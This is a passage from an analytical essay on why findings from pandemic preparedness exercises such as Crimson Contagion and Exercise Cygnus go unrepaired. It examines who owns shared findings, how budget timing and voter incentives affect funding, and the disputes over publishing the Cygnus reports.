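The 44 percent is probably too high for exercises in general. The auditors deliberately chose exercise reports with many federal participants, because those were more likely to contain shared findings, and they warn that the sample doesn't represent all reports. But they also counted only findings shared among federal agencies, which leaves out any that one federal agency shared with a state or a hospital. Whatever the exact share, shared findings were common and nobody had the job of following them up. Officials at all four departments in the audit (Homeland Security, Defense, Health and Human Services, and Agriculture)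 confirmed that no mechanism existed to make agencies carry out corrective actions across the government.

The officials also described an informal substitute, in which planners often build a problem exposed by one exercise into the scenario for the next. They credited this practice with steady improvement since 2009. It is a sensible way to choose what to rehearse, but exercise planners usually can't order another department to change its procedures between exercises.

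### Why shared findings lose their owners

The head of each agency is responsible for that agency's corrections, so a fault that lies between two agencies can be missing from both improvement plans, or appear in both while each agency waits for the other to act. The confusion over who led the response in Crimson Contagion is one example. Another comes from Britain, where Public Health England reviewed its services at ports in 2017. It found that several bodies were responsible for health there, including itself, the border police, local councils and the health service, and that no document described how they should work together.

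Hallett heard that Public Health England counted border controls among the "wicked issues" it could not resolve without help from almost everyone in government. The agency did write a description of each body's role. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a joint program that included emergency plans for all significant ports, exercises to test them, and quarantine facilities. None of these actions was complete when Covid-19 arrived. Divided legal powers added to the confusion, because the UK government controls the border but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy.

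The people responsible for acting on a finding may also leave. Two associations of public health officials told the American auditors that lessons from exercises did not pass from one administration to the next. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security agreed that each administration sets its own priorities, and said that long-serving staff who remembered earlier exercises provided continuity. But those staff also retire or change jobs. A fix that requires new laws or equipment can easily take longer than a minister or cabinet secretary stays in office, so the successor inherits someone else's promise about an exercise the successor never saw.

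Staff turnover does less damage when a finding belongs to an office rather than a person, because the next holder of the post finds it on the office's list. But the office also needs enough staff to act on it. In November 2019 an internal email in Northern Ireland described the civil contingencies branch as "not fit for purpose" after years without enough money or people.

Patterns can also go unnoticed because no one reads all the reports. FEMA reviews after-action reports submitted to its National Exercise Program when it sets priorities for each two-year cycle, but many exercises take place outside the program. GAO had detailed information on 42 exercises, and the reports on 14 of them did not identify the capabilities tested, which makes those exercises harder to compare with the others.

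A committee can look like an answer to all this, but its members still answer to their own departments. The auditors' own recommendations have this problem. They made four recommendations and addressed each one to all four departments, which is why the total is 16. The four secretaries were to work through the Biodefense Steering Committee, made up of the heads of agencies, and make sure that a lower-level team did the following:

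- define the capabilities the country needs for a major biological emergency;
- set priorities for exercising them;
- issue guidance on how to report them;
- review exercise results for patterns and root causes, and name the agencies responsible for fixing them.

The auditors understandably wanted all four departments to be full partners, since none could do the work alone. But if the team never does the work, each secretary can point to three others with the same duty. The Defense Department agreed only partly, and questioned whether it should lead efforts to gather information from states and standardize their reports.

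### One department, a central unit or a statutory body

Governments have tried or considered three ways to give shared findings an owner.

| Remedy | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One lead department | Has the experts, staff and budget | Cannot order other departments to act |
| A central unit in the White House or Cabinet Office | Can call departments together and speak for the president or prime minister | Small, easily diverted, and dependent on the leader's interest |
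| An independent statutory body | Can outlast a government and criticize it | Can advise, but usually cannot order or pay for anything |

Britain's health department was the lead department for pandemics. Hallett's inquiry judged the lead-department model "not appropriate" for emergencies that affect the whole of society. It recommended that the government abolish the model for those emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge of them. The inquiry said the most important of its ten proposals was to create an independent statutory body that would advise on preparedness and make recommendations.

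Ministers accepted neither change in full. *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that the government's reply in January 2025 kept lead departments and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside them. Ministers agreed that independent advice was essential, but argued that the government must remain accountable for policy and spending. They promised only to spend more time working out how to provide the advice.

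The Cabinet Office's record weakens the case for putting it in sole charge, because its emergency unit set pandemic work aside for no-deal planning. A central unit's closeness to the prime minister gives it influence, but its staff tend to be moved to whatever is worrying the prime minister at the time. It is best at settling disputes, such as who runs health checks at a port. An expert department is better placed to write a testing plan.

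The statutory body Hallett proposed would have made recommendations that ministers could reject in public. The ministers' objection to it has some force, because an unelected body should not decide how much a country spends on empty hospital beds, but the proposal would not have given it that power. Such a body would monitor corrective actions rather than own them, so a department would still have to carry out each one.

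GAO is a monitor of this type. It is independent of the departments it audits, has a legal basis, and tracks its recommendations for years, but it cannot make departments act on them. In February 2009 it recommended that three departments, including HHS, regularly review assessments of outbreaks that had spread from animals to people, to identify common problems. It eventually closed those recommendations as not implemented. Twelve years later, it made a very similar recommendation.

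Combining the three looks more promising than using any one alone. One department could own each corrective action, a central unit could rule on disputes and missed deadlines, and an outside body could publish a list of unfinished actions. The US armed forces had a simpler option in 1987, when the Pentagon put air, sea and land transport under one command. Civilian governments rarely have that option, because hospitals, ports and schools do not answer to a single commander.

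### The American owners since 2021

It is easy for a department to agree with an auditor. Three of the four departments accepted the 2021 recommendations in full, and the auditors listed what it would take to close them: a final set of capabilities with evidence that states and other partners had contributed, a regular process for setting exercise priorities, written guidance on reporting, and a working system for finding patterns and root causes. It isn't clear that the departments have since done all four. In January 2022 the auditors added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to their list of federal activities at high risk of failure, and it was still on the list in the February 2025 edition. The listing is a judgment on the department as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular recommendation remains open.

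The White House has repeatedly changed how it manages pandemic preparedness. President Obama's staff created a directorate for global health security in the National Security Council in response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Trump administration merged it into another directorate in 2018, and the Biden administration restored it in 2021. President Biden also created the position of Covid-19 response coordinator on his first day in office, and a new National Biodefense Strategy followed in October 2022. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but each required somebody to carry the open findings over from the old structure to the new one, and no rule assigned that job to anyone.

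The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy had a firmer basis because Congress had written it into law, but a law that creates a post doesn't necessarily make a president fill it. The office was largely empty in 2025, so the United States seems to have entered 2026 with a legal owner for pandemic preparedness but hardly anyone to do the work.

This is evidence that a statute alone would not protect an office from a change of government. It is weaker evidence against Hallett's proposal, because the American office sits inside the White House and depends on the president for its staff, whereas a body with its own board and budget would be harder to strip of staff.

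HHS, which owned most of the Crimson Contagion findings, announced in March 2025 that it would move the emergency preparedness office that ran the exercise into the CDC. The merged agency could be a better owner for some findings, such as those about inconsistent advice to the states, because one director would be responsible for both organizations. But the finding that HHS could not direct other departments would belong to an office one level further from the cabinet.

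## Paying for the repair, or deciding not to

An owner with the authority to correct a weakness still needs money and staff, and the exercise budget rarely covers either. Organizers budget for the event itself, which means scenario writers, evaluators, travel and a report. They can't price the repairs in advance because nobody knows what will need repairing until the exercise is over. They also tend to work for a different body from the one that would pay for the repairs. A health department's exercise team can show that hospitals need more isolation rooms, but each hospital decides whether to build them.

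GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) reports that two federal grant programs track whether recipients complete required activities on time but don't collect information on whether they have the abilities the programs are meant to build, such as large-scale laboratory testing. In fiscal year 2024, CDC awarded $654 million through the Public Health Emergency Preparedness program (PHEP), which supports state and local health departments, and another HHS agency awarded $240 million through the Hospital Preparedness Program. Over five years, recipients must complete 34 activities for PHEP and 29 for the hospital program, including exercises and after-action reports. A state could therefore run an exercise, report that its laboratories could not handle the volume of tests, and have both activities counted as complete without expanding a laboratory.

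The agencies used to require a yearly self-assessment of these abilities, but dropped it in 2024 to reduce paperwork. CDC officials also told the auditors that a standard measure is hard to design because places face such different threats. Officials in three of the eight states, cities and territories the auditors studied said scarce resources would go to the required activities, which could leave gaps in ability unaddressed.

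### How a finding misses the budget

The American federal fiscal year starts on October 1, and agencies normally send their requests to the White House budget office more than a year earlier. When Crimson Contagion ended in mid-August 2019, agencies were finishing their requests for fiscal year 2021. The draft findings came out in October, just too late, and the final report in January. On the normal schedule, the fiscal year 2022 request was the first that could have taken full account of them, with money arriving in October 2021, more than two years after the exercise. An agency can amend its request late, but the repair then has to displace something that officials have already defended.

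Britain's timing was worse, because in November 2015, 11 months before Exercise Cygnus, the Treasury had set departments' day-to-day budgets up to March 2020. To act on the exercise's lessons, the health department would normally have had to take money from its other work.

Agencies can also be slow to hand out money that the legislature has approved. In the explanatory statement on 2026 health spending, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Congress told agencies to announce competitive grants at least four months before the money expires.

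Better scheduling would solve part of the problem at almost no cost. An exercise held in the autumn, with a report by February, would give an American agency the findings before it started drafting its next budget request.

### Cash, staff time and political attention

Officials often call a repair "unfunded" when the real shortage is staff time. Stockpiles, laboratories and spare beds do need money, but plans, agreements and contact lists mostly need the time of existing staff, and the British pandemic program lost those people to planning for a no-deal Brexit. Extra money does little to fix this in the short run, because new planners take months to hire and train.

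Temporary money is a particularly poor substitute for steady funding. Governments spend heavily during an emergency and then stop, so health departments lose the staff they hired. Trust for America's Health, an advocacy group that wants a larger program, makes this argument in its briefing *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026).

Some staff time could be freed without new money. Officials in six of the eight places GAO studied said the two grant programs could coordinate their required activities better, which would save them the work of figuring out how one activity could satisfy both. The two agencies managed the grants jointly from 2012 to 2018, but now rely on informal monthly meetings.

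Political attention is scarce because only a few people can move money or staff between departments, and they lose interest quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys seem to have asked slightly different questions, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. After a hurricane in 1965, the federal government had expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck.

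### Whether voters reward preparedness

Politicians may neglect repairs because voters give them no credit for making them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this by comparing federal spending in American counties with damage from natural disasters and with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties can't explain the results.

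Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. In a separate national estimate, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Only payments made directly to individuals had this effect. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even for large projects or those that started and finished within one presidential term.

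Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. FEMA officials told the researchers that the growing emphasis on relief came partly from criticism that the government had failed to help victims of disasters such as Hurricane Andrew.

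Using the same data, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime, assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent yearly depreciation. They warn that these are averages. If governments do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage.

The $15 figure is also a poor guide to the value of acting on exercise findings. The researchers separately estimated the effect of spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training and contingency planning, which is close to what most after-action reports recommend. They could not detect any effect of that spending on damage. This doesn't show that training is useless, because the data cover property and crops rather than lives, and a well-run response can't stop a house from flooding. But the $15 figure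 comes largely from projects such as flood control, so it is weak support for a new pandemic plan.

Later researchers have questioned whether voters are to blame. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters are rational but can't see politicians' motives. In the model, voters know that the government spends too little on prevention, reelect incumbents anyway, and would punish one who spent more. Voters might punish the extra spending in part because they suspect it serves the politician instead of the public.

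Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In the first survey, 69 percent would give prevention priority over relief and 20 percent the reverse. Each respondent also rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Raising spending on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. The researchers also found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had put to voters and that dealt only with preparing for disasters. Voters passed 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all state referendums referred by legislatures over a similar period.

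Both sets of results could be right. Survey respondents knew what the governor had spent, whereas few real voters know what their government spends on flood defenses, let alone on a hospital reporting system. Gilens and colleagues suggest that lack of publicity may explain why voters don't reward spending on prevention, and cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about it. Still, it is easier to support "prevention" in a questionnaire than a tax to pay for a particular warehouse, and the respondents were not a random sample of the population. Short, one of the researchers, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties back it and officials explain why it is needed. Few repairs that come out of exercises meet all three conditions.

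### Preparedness grants before 2020 and now

American preparedness grants grew quickly after the attacks of 2001 and then shrank. PHEP received more than $900 million a year in its early years and about $675 million in fiscal year 2019, a drop of more than a quarter before inflation. The hospital program fell by roughly half from its peak of about $515 million. Some decline was reasonable, because early grants paid for equipment and systems that states needed to buy only once. But states must pay for salaries and training every year, and the cuts came in the same decade as the exercises that repeatedly revealed weak coordination between health agencies.

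PHEP's budget has since recovered a little. Trust for America's Health reports $735 million for both 2025 and 2026, and asks for $1 billion in 2027. GAO's figure of $654 million for 2024 is lower, probably because it counts only the money that reached states and other recipients. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since 2002, so the program can buy less than half of what it could at the start. CDC's main public health budget was also almost flat, at $9.227 billion for 2026, 0.2 percent less than the year before (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

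Although these totals are steady, states face considerable uncertainty about their funding. In February 2026 the Trump administration moved to withdraw about $600 million of public health grants from California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota (*Trump administration to cut $600 million in health funding from Minnesota*, The New York Times, 2026). A spokesperson said the grants did not reflect the agency's priorities. The four states sued, calling the cuts illegal and politically motivated (*States Sue to Block $600 Million Cut to Public Health Funds*, HealthDay, 2026). A month before the administration moved to withdraw the grants, HHS had paused $5 billion of grants to health departments, then lifted the pause within 24 hours.

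Minnesota's share of the cuts was about $38 million from a public health infrastructure grant that was separate from PHEP and had more than a year left to run. Officials said they had been using the grant partly for emergency planning and response (Minnesota Department of Health, *CDC terminates grant for Minnesota meant to strengthen public health infrastructure*, 2026). A health department that can lose a grant partway through has good reason not to hire the permanent staff that many corrective actions need.

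Congress has resisted deeper cuts. Last year it rejected the president's plan to reorganize HHS and cut the department's funding, and it was going to do so again, according to *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (Faust, 2026), a newsletter by a physician who opposes the cuts.

### An invented example of costs and benefits

Suppose an exercise shows that a country's hospitals would run out of oxygen in a severe epidemic. In this invented example, the repair costs $20 million a year. An epidemic that severe has a 2 percent chance of occurring in any year and would cause $5 billion in losses, including a money value for lives. The repair would cut those losses by 40 percent, or $2 billion.

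The expected loss without the repair is 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million a year. The repair prevents 40 percent of that, so it is worth $40 million a year, twice what it costs.

The minister who has to approve the repair will be in office for two years. If the risk of an epidemic is 2 percent a year, the chance of none in that time is about 96 percent. She would almost certainly spend $40 million with no visible benefit, while some other program went without the money. Even over ten years, the chance of no epidemic is 82 percent, and an epidemic becomes more likely than not only after 35 years. The repair can therefore go unfunded even when everyone involved is sensible and honest.

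The result depends heavily on the 2 percent.

| Yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected loss per year | Yearly benefit of the repair | Benefit minus cost | Chance of no epidemic in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million | $40 million | +$20 million | 96% |
| 1% | $50 million | $20 million | 0 | 98% |
| 0.5% | $25 million | $10 million | −$10 million | 99% |

The repair breaks even if the yearly chance of disaster is 1 percent. At 0.5 percent, it costs twice what it is worth, and the minister should turn it down. Experts can easily disagree about whether the chance of a rare disaster is 2 percent or 0.5 percent, because there are few past cases to count. The effect of the repair is also uncertain. If it cut losses by only 20 percent, it would barely pay for itself even at a 2 percent chance.

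The chance that the minister sees no epidemic, shown in the last column, is almost the same in all three rows. She can therefore learn almost nothing from her own time in office, or a predecessor's, about whether the repair is worth buying.

The sums leave out some things that matter. The same oxygen system might help in an ordinary bad winter, which would raise its value. A government might also pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they insure their houses. But a repair that passes the test can still be a poor choice if another use of the $20 million would save more.

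### When it is reasonable to leave a finding open

An exercise can reveal more weaknesses than any government should fix. But a decision to leave one unfixed should meet three conditions, because to outsiders it looks the same as forgetting the weakness.

Someone should record the decision along with the estimates behind it. If the file on the oxygen finding includes the 0.5 percent estimate and the reasons for it, rather than just "not a priority", a scientist who later has evidence of a higher risk can show that the answer has changed.

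The record should name the person who decided whether to pay for the repair, and that person should have the power to fund it. The minister can accept the risk of leaving a problem unrepaired and answer for that decision later, but an exercise planner who closes a finding because she knows there is no money doesn't have the authority to accept that risk.

The decision also needs a review date, perhaps two years ahead, and a list of events that would trigger an earlier review, such as an outbreak abroad or a cheaper repair. The British pause for no-deal planning met the first two conditions reasonably well but failed this one, because the board that should have reviewed it stopped meeting.

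Federal agencies in the United States do something similar for computer security. Before a system goes into use, a named senior official must sign an authorization accepting its remaining risks, and the agency keeps a list of known weaknesses with planned dates for correcting them. Emergency planners could adapt this, although the risk from a weak password is much easier to assess than the risk from a pandemic.

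This could give departments a respectable way to do nothing. An official who wants to close a finding can choose a low probability, and in the example, lowering it from 2 percent to 0.5 percent is enough. A signature alone won't prevent this, so someone outside the department should check the estimates. If the answer depends on a number that experts dispute, the record should include that dispute.

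A department can already let a finding lapse without giving a reason or naming who decided, and many do. Under these rules, it would have to record its reasoning where an auditor or a successor could challenge it. The rules should not cover repairs that cost almost nothing, such as updating a list of phone numbers, because writing up the refusal would take longer than doing the work. Reviewers should also look at all the accepted weaknesses together, because a single pandemic could expose ten that each looked tolerable alone.

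### Ways to pay for repairs

Organizers could reserve part of the exercise budget, say a tenth, for small repairs, and those responsible for the repairs could draw on it within a few months. This would suit procedural faults such as those in Crimson Contagion, which had no money behind its corrections. The reserve would be too small to pay for a laboratory, and a tenth of a tabletop exercise's budget would buy almost nothing. Documented examples of such a reserve seem to be rare.

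The nearest equivalents are tied to real disasters. After a major disaster, FEMA's Hazard Mitigation Grant Program gives states money to reduce future damage, set as a percentage of FEMA's other spending on that disaster. Until 1995, according to a history quoted by Healy and Malhotra, this was the main source of federal money for local mitigation, so communities generally got help only after a disaster. A 2018 law let FEMA also set aside up to 6 percent of its disaster grant spending for projects in advance of a disaster. FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the resulting program, and a group of states sued to restore it. Setting repair money by formula protects it from the yearly budget contest, but not from an administration that wants to stop spending it.

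FEMA also tried small grants to communities. In the late 1990s its Project Impact gave 57 of them $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Participants valued the program, and some people credited it with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001, which struck on the day the Bush administration canceled it. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who had run the program, did 1.9 points better in counties with grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since other differences between the counties could explain it.

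Another option is a required budget line in which each department lists its open findings above a certain cost, with the amount it wants for each or its reason for requesting nothing. This wouldn't provide any money, but legislators could no longer say that nobody had told them. The 2026 spending agreement already requires departments to send Congress a cumulative list every quarter of the reports they still owe, with the actions taken and planned on each. A similar list of unrepaired weaknesses would need few new procedures, although officials could end up giving the same excuse every year.

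Existing grants could also pay for more repairs. GAO recommended in February 2026 that CDC and its sister agency collect information on gaps in states' abilities, and suggested using the after-action reports that states already submit. HHS agreed. FEMA already requires the states it funds to report on their abilities every year, and uses the reports to help decide where money should go. Without waiting for such a system, Washington State used PHEP money to plan, train for and exercise the delivery of medical supplies, and its own money to buy air cleaners. In the 2023 wildfire season it delivered the cleaners within 24 hours of each order. Trust for America's Health chose to publicize this success, so it may not be typical.

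Large physical repairs may require borrowing and public attention. In January 2005 experts were warning that the levees of California's Central Valley could fail catastrophically, but the state took no large-scale action. After Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, supporters of a levee bond cited the disaster in their ballot argument, and in 2006 California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64 percent of the vote. In Los Angeles, 67 percent voted yes, though most of the money was for places far away. An owner who can't get money for a repair this year can still have the design and cost estimate ready for when a disaster elsewhere builds public support for it.

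## Deciding who may see the findings

Californians approved the levee bond after a flood that the whole country had watched. Exercise findings rarely get that much attention, because the bodies that hold the reports usually decide who else may read them. The British government kept its report on Exercise Cygnus from the public for more than three years. The reasons for secrecy can now be tested against what is known about who asked for the report and how officials replied.

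### Who received the Cygnus report

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, finished on July 13, 2017, suggested that the "appropriate organisations" review the lessons and decide whether they needed to do more. They could do so only if they had the report. According to Pegg (2020), in *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?*, the report went to the exercise's participants, who included only eight of the 42 local resilience forums.

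Mark Lloyd, then chief executive of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, told the Covid-19 inquiry that local government could not read the conclusions until ministers published them in 2020. openDemocracy's *Results of pandemic planning exercises kept secret from local councils* reports his evidence. The two accounts conflict unless the report went to councils in the eight forums but not to the association or other councils, which is the most likely explanation. More forums had planned to take part, but some dropped out when the exercise was postponed by two years, so the delay probably also reduced the number of people who saw the results.

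The Cabinet Office does not seem to have filled the gap. When a campaigner later asked for anything it had sent the forums in the year after the exercise to help them prepare, it replied that, apart from the main report, it held only the minutes of the simulated meetings and the forums' own submissions. Local planners did get workshops and a planning standard in 2018, so they received some of the remedies but not the evidence for them.

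Other documents reached even fewer people. Lloyd said he and his colleagues first saw a May 2018 draft framework for managing excess deaths through the inquiry. He said the same of Exercise Alice, a coronavirus rehearsal that he described as the first time planning had included quarantine. Yet the UK Health Security Agency had released the Alice report to a campaigner in October 2021, nearly two years before Lloyd gave evidence.

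Less is known about whether care providers saw the findings. NHS England's briefing paper on adult social care reported about 90,000 vacancies in the sector, and the health department withheld the paper until July 2021. There is no sign that anyone sent the Cygnus report to the private companies that run most care homes.

### Requests, a leak and publication

On April 20, 2020, Moosa Qureshi, a hospital doctor, asked the health department for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. His campaign's log, Cygnus Reports' *A Timeline of Political Evasion*, is hostile to the government but quotes the official replies. The department rejected his request on May 19 as too broad. He narrowed it two days later, and the department postponed its decision four times between June and September.

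By then anyone could read the report, because the Guardian had published a leaked copy on May 7, which was 57 pages long according to BreakingNews.ie (2020). Officials still refused to release it. In a submission that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published, they told a minister that the department, the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and Public Health England had so far declined every request, including questions from both Houses of Parliament. They recommended releasing it.

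The decision then waited for the minister. Another person who had asked for the report complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Freedom of Information Act. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2020), dated September 21, records the department's explanation that it could not reply until the health secretary was satisfied, because the matter involved leaked material and was "extremely sensitive". The commissioner accepted that the pandemic had put the department under exceptional strain, but she pointed out that the law did not require his personal approval and that waiting for it would give ministers a "pocket veto" over inconvenient requests.

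A week later the ICO ordered the department to answer Qureshi within 20 working days, and Matt Hancock published the report on October 20, 166 days after the leak. According to Leigh Day (2020), the law firm acting for Qureshi, the official text was identical to the leaked one.

Qureshi had also gone to court for the papers that followed the exercise. On November 3 the government's lawyers said the department had no more documents relevant to his case, and he withdrew it. On December 18 the Telegraph published evidence that NHS England had sent the department a paper on hospital surge and triage in December 2017. Qureshi asked for that paper and the one on social care, and the department refused. ICO's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2021), a ruling of June 17, ordered their release, and the department complied by the end of July.

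### How Crimson Contagion became public

The American findings stayed restricted for a much shorter time. HHS had its draft in October 2019, and The New York Times published an account of it on March 19, 2020. According to HuffPost, the White House replied that it had moved to increase funding for a pandemic program at HHS and that an executive order had since improved the supply of influenza vaccine. It is unclear when HHS first released the final version, which is dated January 2020, but by August 2021 GAO was discussing the findings openly.

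For most of that period the agencies were still writing their recommendations, so the restriction had little time to do harm. Officials in the 38 states that had not taken part were the most likely to have lost out, because they had no obvious way to learn before March 2020 what had confused the participating states.

### Would people speak less frankly?

The British Cabinet Office made the fullest case for secrecy in 2021, after Qureshi asked for the minutes of the four simulated COBR meetings and the reports that local forums had submitted during the exercise. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2021), dated July 19, quotes the department's argument at length. The Cabinet Office argued that participants must be able to test plans without fearing public discussion of their simulated decisions, and that ministers and officials must then be able to examine the lessons "with complete candour". Otherwise,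 it said, officials would worry about how their advice looked and local forums would take less part in national exercises.

The commissioner let it withhold these records. Participants had produced them "in the heat of battle", in a scenario extreme enough to call for options nobody would normally consider, and a reader might mistake an idea tried out in the exercise for an organization's real policy. She also thought the main report already covered the issues they raised. But a month earlier she had rejected similar arguments from the health department about the triage and social care papers, because their authors had had plenty of time to analyze and reflect. This distinction seems sensible, since it protects remarks made by tired officials on the second day of an exercise while still letting the public see conclusions a department reached 14 months later.

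How much disclosure would reduce candor is less clear. Qureshi argued that ministers are the least likely to be frightened out of giving an opinion, and that a lot of Cygnus material was already public without obviously silencing anyone. The Cabinet Office claimed only that disclosure would make ministers spend more effort on presentation, not that it would stop them from doing their jobs. Neither side compared exercises whose records became public with those whose records stayed private, so the commissioner had to judge how plausible their arguments were.

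Research supports the premise only in part. Patel lists liability and political response among the barriers to insightful after-action reports, along with shortages of staff time and analytical skill, but she took the list from earlier work and did not test it. She gave higher scores to reports on real events, which is slight evidence against the premise because a real event is much more likely than an exercise to lead to a lawsuit. However, she suggests that agencies may put more effort into reviewing real events, which could also explain the higher scores.

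People also fear blame from their own bosses. Incident managers told Donahue and Tuohy that agencies leave out awkward details, and keeping a report confidential would not fix that if the same chief approves it. Nifty Nugget's players had both a "no-fault" promise and secret results, so we can't tell from that exercise which protection made them frank.

### Would publication help an enemy?

The security argument for restricting findings is weaker for exercises about natural influenza, where there is no attacker to exploit them, than for exercises about an anthrax attack. A terrorist could use a report that showed which city would be slowest to notice a release.

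British bodies cited national security much more widely. In March 2021 Public Health England used it to refuse even to say how many pandemic exercises it had joined since 2015. Two months later it disclosed that there had been 11. In July it published most of the report on one of them, Exercise Typhon, but removed details of its own emergency procedures. In ICO's *Public Health England* (2021), a ruling of September 15, the commissioner found that the agency had not shown that the national security exemption applied, and ordered it to hand over the rest. Essex's fire service also cited national security when Qureshi asked for the local forum's notes on Cygnus. It then said it did not hold them, but released some in June 2021 after the commissioner ruled that it did.

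Publishing most of Cygnus's findings, such as that hospitals had no spare beds and councils had no joint plan for mortuaries, would have given a hostile government little that it could not have learned from newspapers. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for faults like those in the Pentagon's WWMCCS computers. An enemy who knew that a power cut at one site could isolate a command would have known what to attack. Even there, the engineers' warnings got a proper audit only after John Bradley had gone to the press.

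### Would the findings mislead the public?

In April 2021 NHS England refused to release the triage paper because patients who learned of it might stay away from hospital and come to harm. The risk is real, since people could decide not to go if they read that doctors may choose patients by their chance of survival. But NHS England offered no evidence for it in the reply that Qureshi's campaign quotes. The commissioner thought the same facts were a reason to disclose. If doctors had to make "literally life and death decisions", she wrote, they needed a clear framework that the public had debated, because people would trust one only if it seemed fair. Leigh Day's *Information Commissioner orders DHSC to disclose pandemic surge planning documents* (2021) gives her reasoning.

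There is better evidence that press reports of an exercise can mislead. HuffPost, summarizing the Times, listed the testing rollout among the steps Crimson Contagion had highlighted, but the exercise skipped the weeks when testing would have started. The Guardian presented the Cygnus leak as a secret warning to ministers about coronavirus in care homes. The Cygnus report included a serious warning that the care system might not cope with the number of people needing care, but none of its 22 lessons was about infection spreading inside homes.

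Both stories came from leaks, and the secrecy was part of what they reported. If the government had published the Cygnus report in 2017, with a page explaining that the organizers had chosen the death toll to strain the system, some readers would still have misunderstood it, but officials would have been available to correct them in a quiet year.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding findings most directly harms the bodies that have to act on them. Lloyd told the inquiry that councils had not planned as they should have because they had not seen the 22 lessons, particularly those on excess deaths, and that knowing about the quarantine questions from Alice would have changed local planning. In Leigh Day's *Exercise Cygnus documents finally disclosed following ICO complaint* (2021), Qureshi makes a similar complaint about hospitals. He thought the triage paper was carefully considered and largely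 usable for Covid-19, but front-line doctors never saw it when they were overwhelmed.

Qureshi thought much less of the social care paper. It proposed putting extra beds in each room and, he says, ignored the risk that patients discharged from hospital would carry infection into care homes. He made that criticism with hindsight, in 2021, but if the draft had been shared with care home managers in 2018, one of them might well have seen the problem, and officials would have had two years to correct it.

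Secrecy also weakens legislators, who have to approve funding. An opposition member of Parliament who had seen the government's own assessment of its plans could have quoted it in any budget debate from 2017 onward.

Outsiders also can't ask about progress on a list they have never seen, and in Britain they had trouble getting answers even after the leak. *NHS Commissioning Board (NHS England) (Health)* (2020) summarizes an ICO ruling that NHS England had missed the legal deadline for answering a request about its response to Cygnus's findings. On June 17, 2021, the commissioner let Public Health England withhold its information on the same subject (ICO, *Public Health England*, 2021). The Department of Health and Social Care told its minister that it had "delivered the biggest and most important work" in every workstream, at roughly the time when officials counted only eight of the 22 lessons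 as fully addressed. Both statements might be defensible, but an outsider with both documents would have asked how they fitted together.

### Did secrecy cause the inaction?

The departments that were supposed to act on Cygnus, Alice and Crimson Contagion already had the findings, so secrecy was probably not the main reason central government's share of the work went undone.

Secrecy may have made neglect easier. If reporters had known in 2019 that the pandemic board existed and had not met for months, ministers would have had to explain why. Publicity helped get NORAD's false alarms fixed quickly. But departments have left some of GAO's published recommendations open for years, so publication doesn't guarantee action. Secrecy seems to have hidden most of the inaction in London and Washington and perhaps prolonged some of it.

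The case is stronger for councils, which can't correct a fault nobody has told them about. But Lloyd's evidence has limits, because he was speaking for councils while the inquiry was also examining their preparations. The Local Government Association (2025) later told the inquiry that many councils already had influenza plans, that no council could have been fully prepared for Covid-19, and that any criticism belonged to the government for failing to involve councils in exercises such as Cygnus. It added that councils must plan around the money they have or can reasonably expect. Reading the report might therefore have improved councils' plans for storing bodies, but it would not have given them new mortuaries.

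Nobody seems to have compared the eight forums that took part with the 34 that didn't. Such a comparison would show, though imperfectly, how much knowing the findings helped in 2020. The eight also got practice from the exercise, and the forums that stayed in after a two-year delay may have been the keenest to begin with.

### Choosing a form of release

An organizer has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

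| Form of release | Weaknesses it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Shortages, unclear roles, missing guidance, and faults that other places probably share | Authors soften the wording |
| Publication without names | Mistakes by one person, hospital or prison | Readers guess who it was, or nobody can tell who must make the repair |
| Redacted version | A general weakness with a few dangerous details, such as the address of a stockpile | Officials cut whatever is embarrassing |
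| Restricted version for those who must act | Faults that an attacker could exploit and that will take years to fix | The list of recipients is too short, and nobody outside applies pressure |
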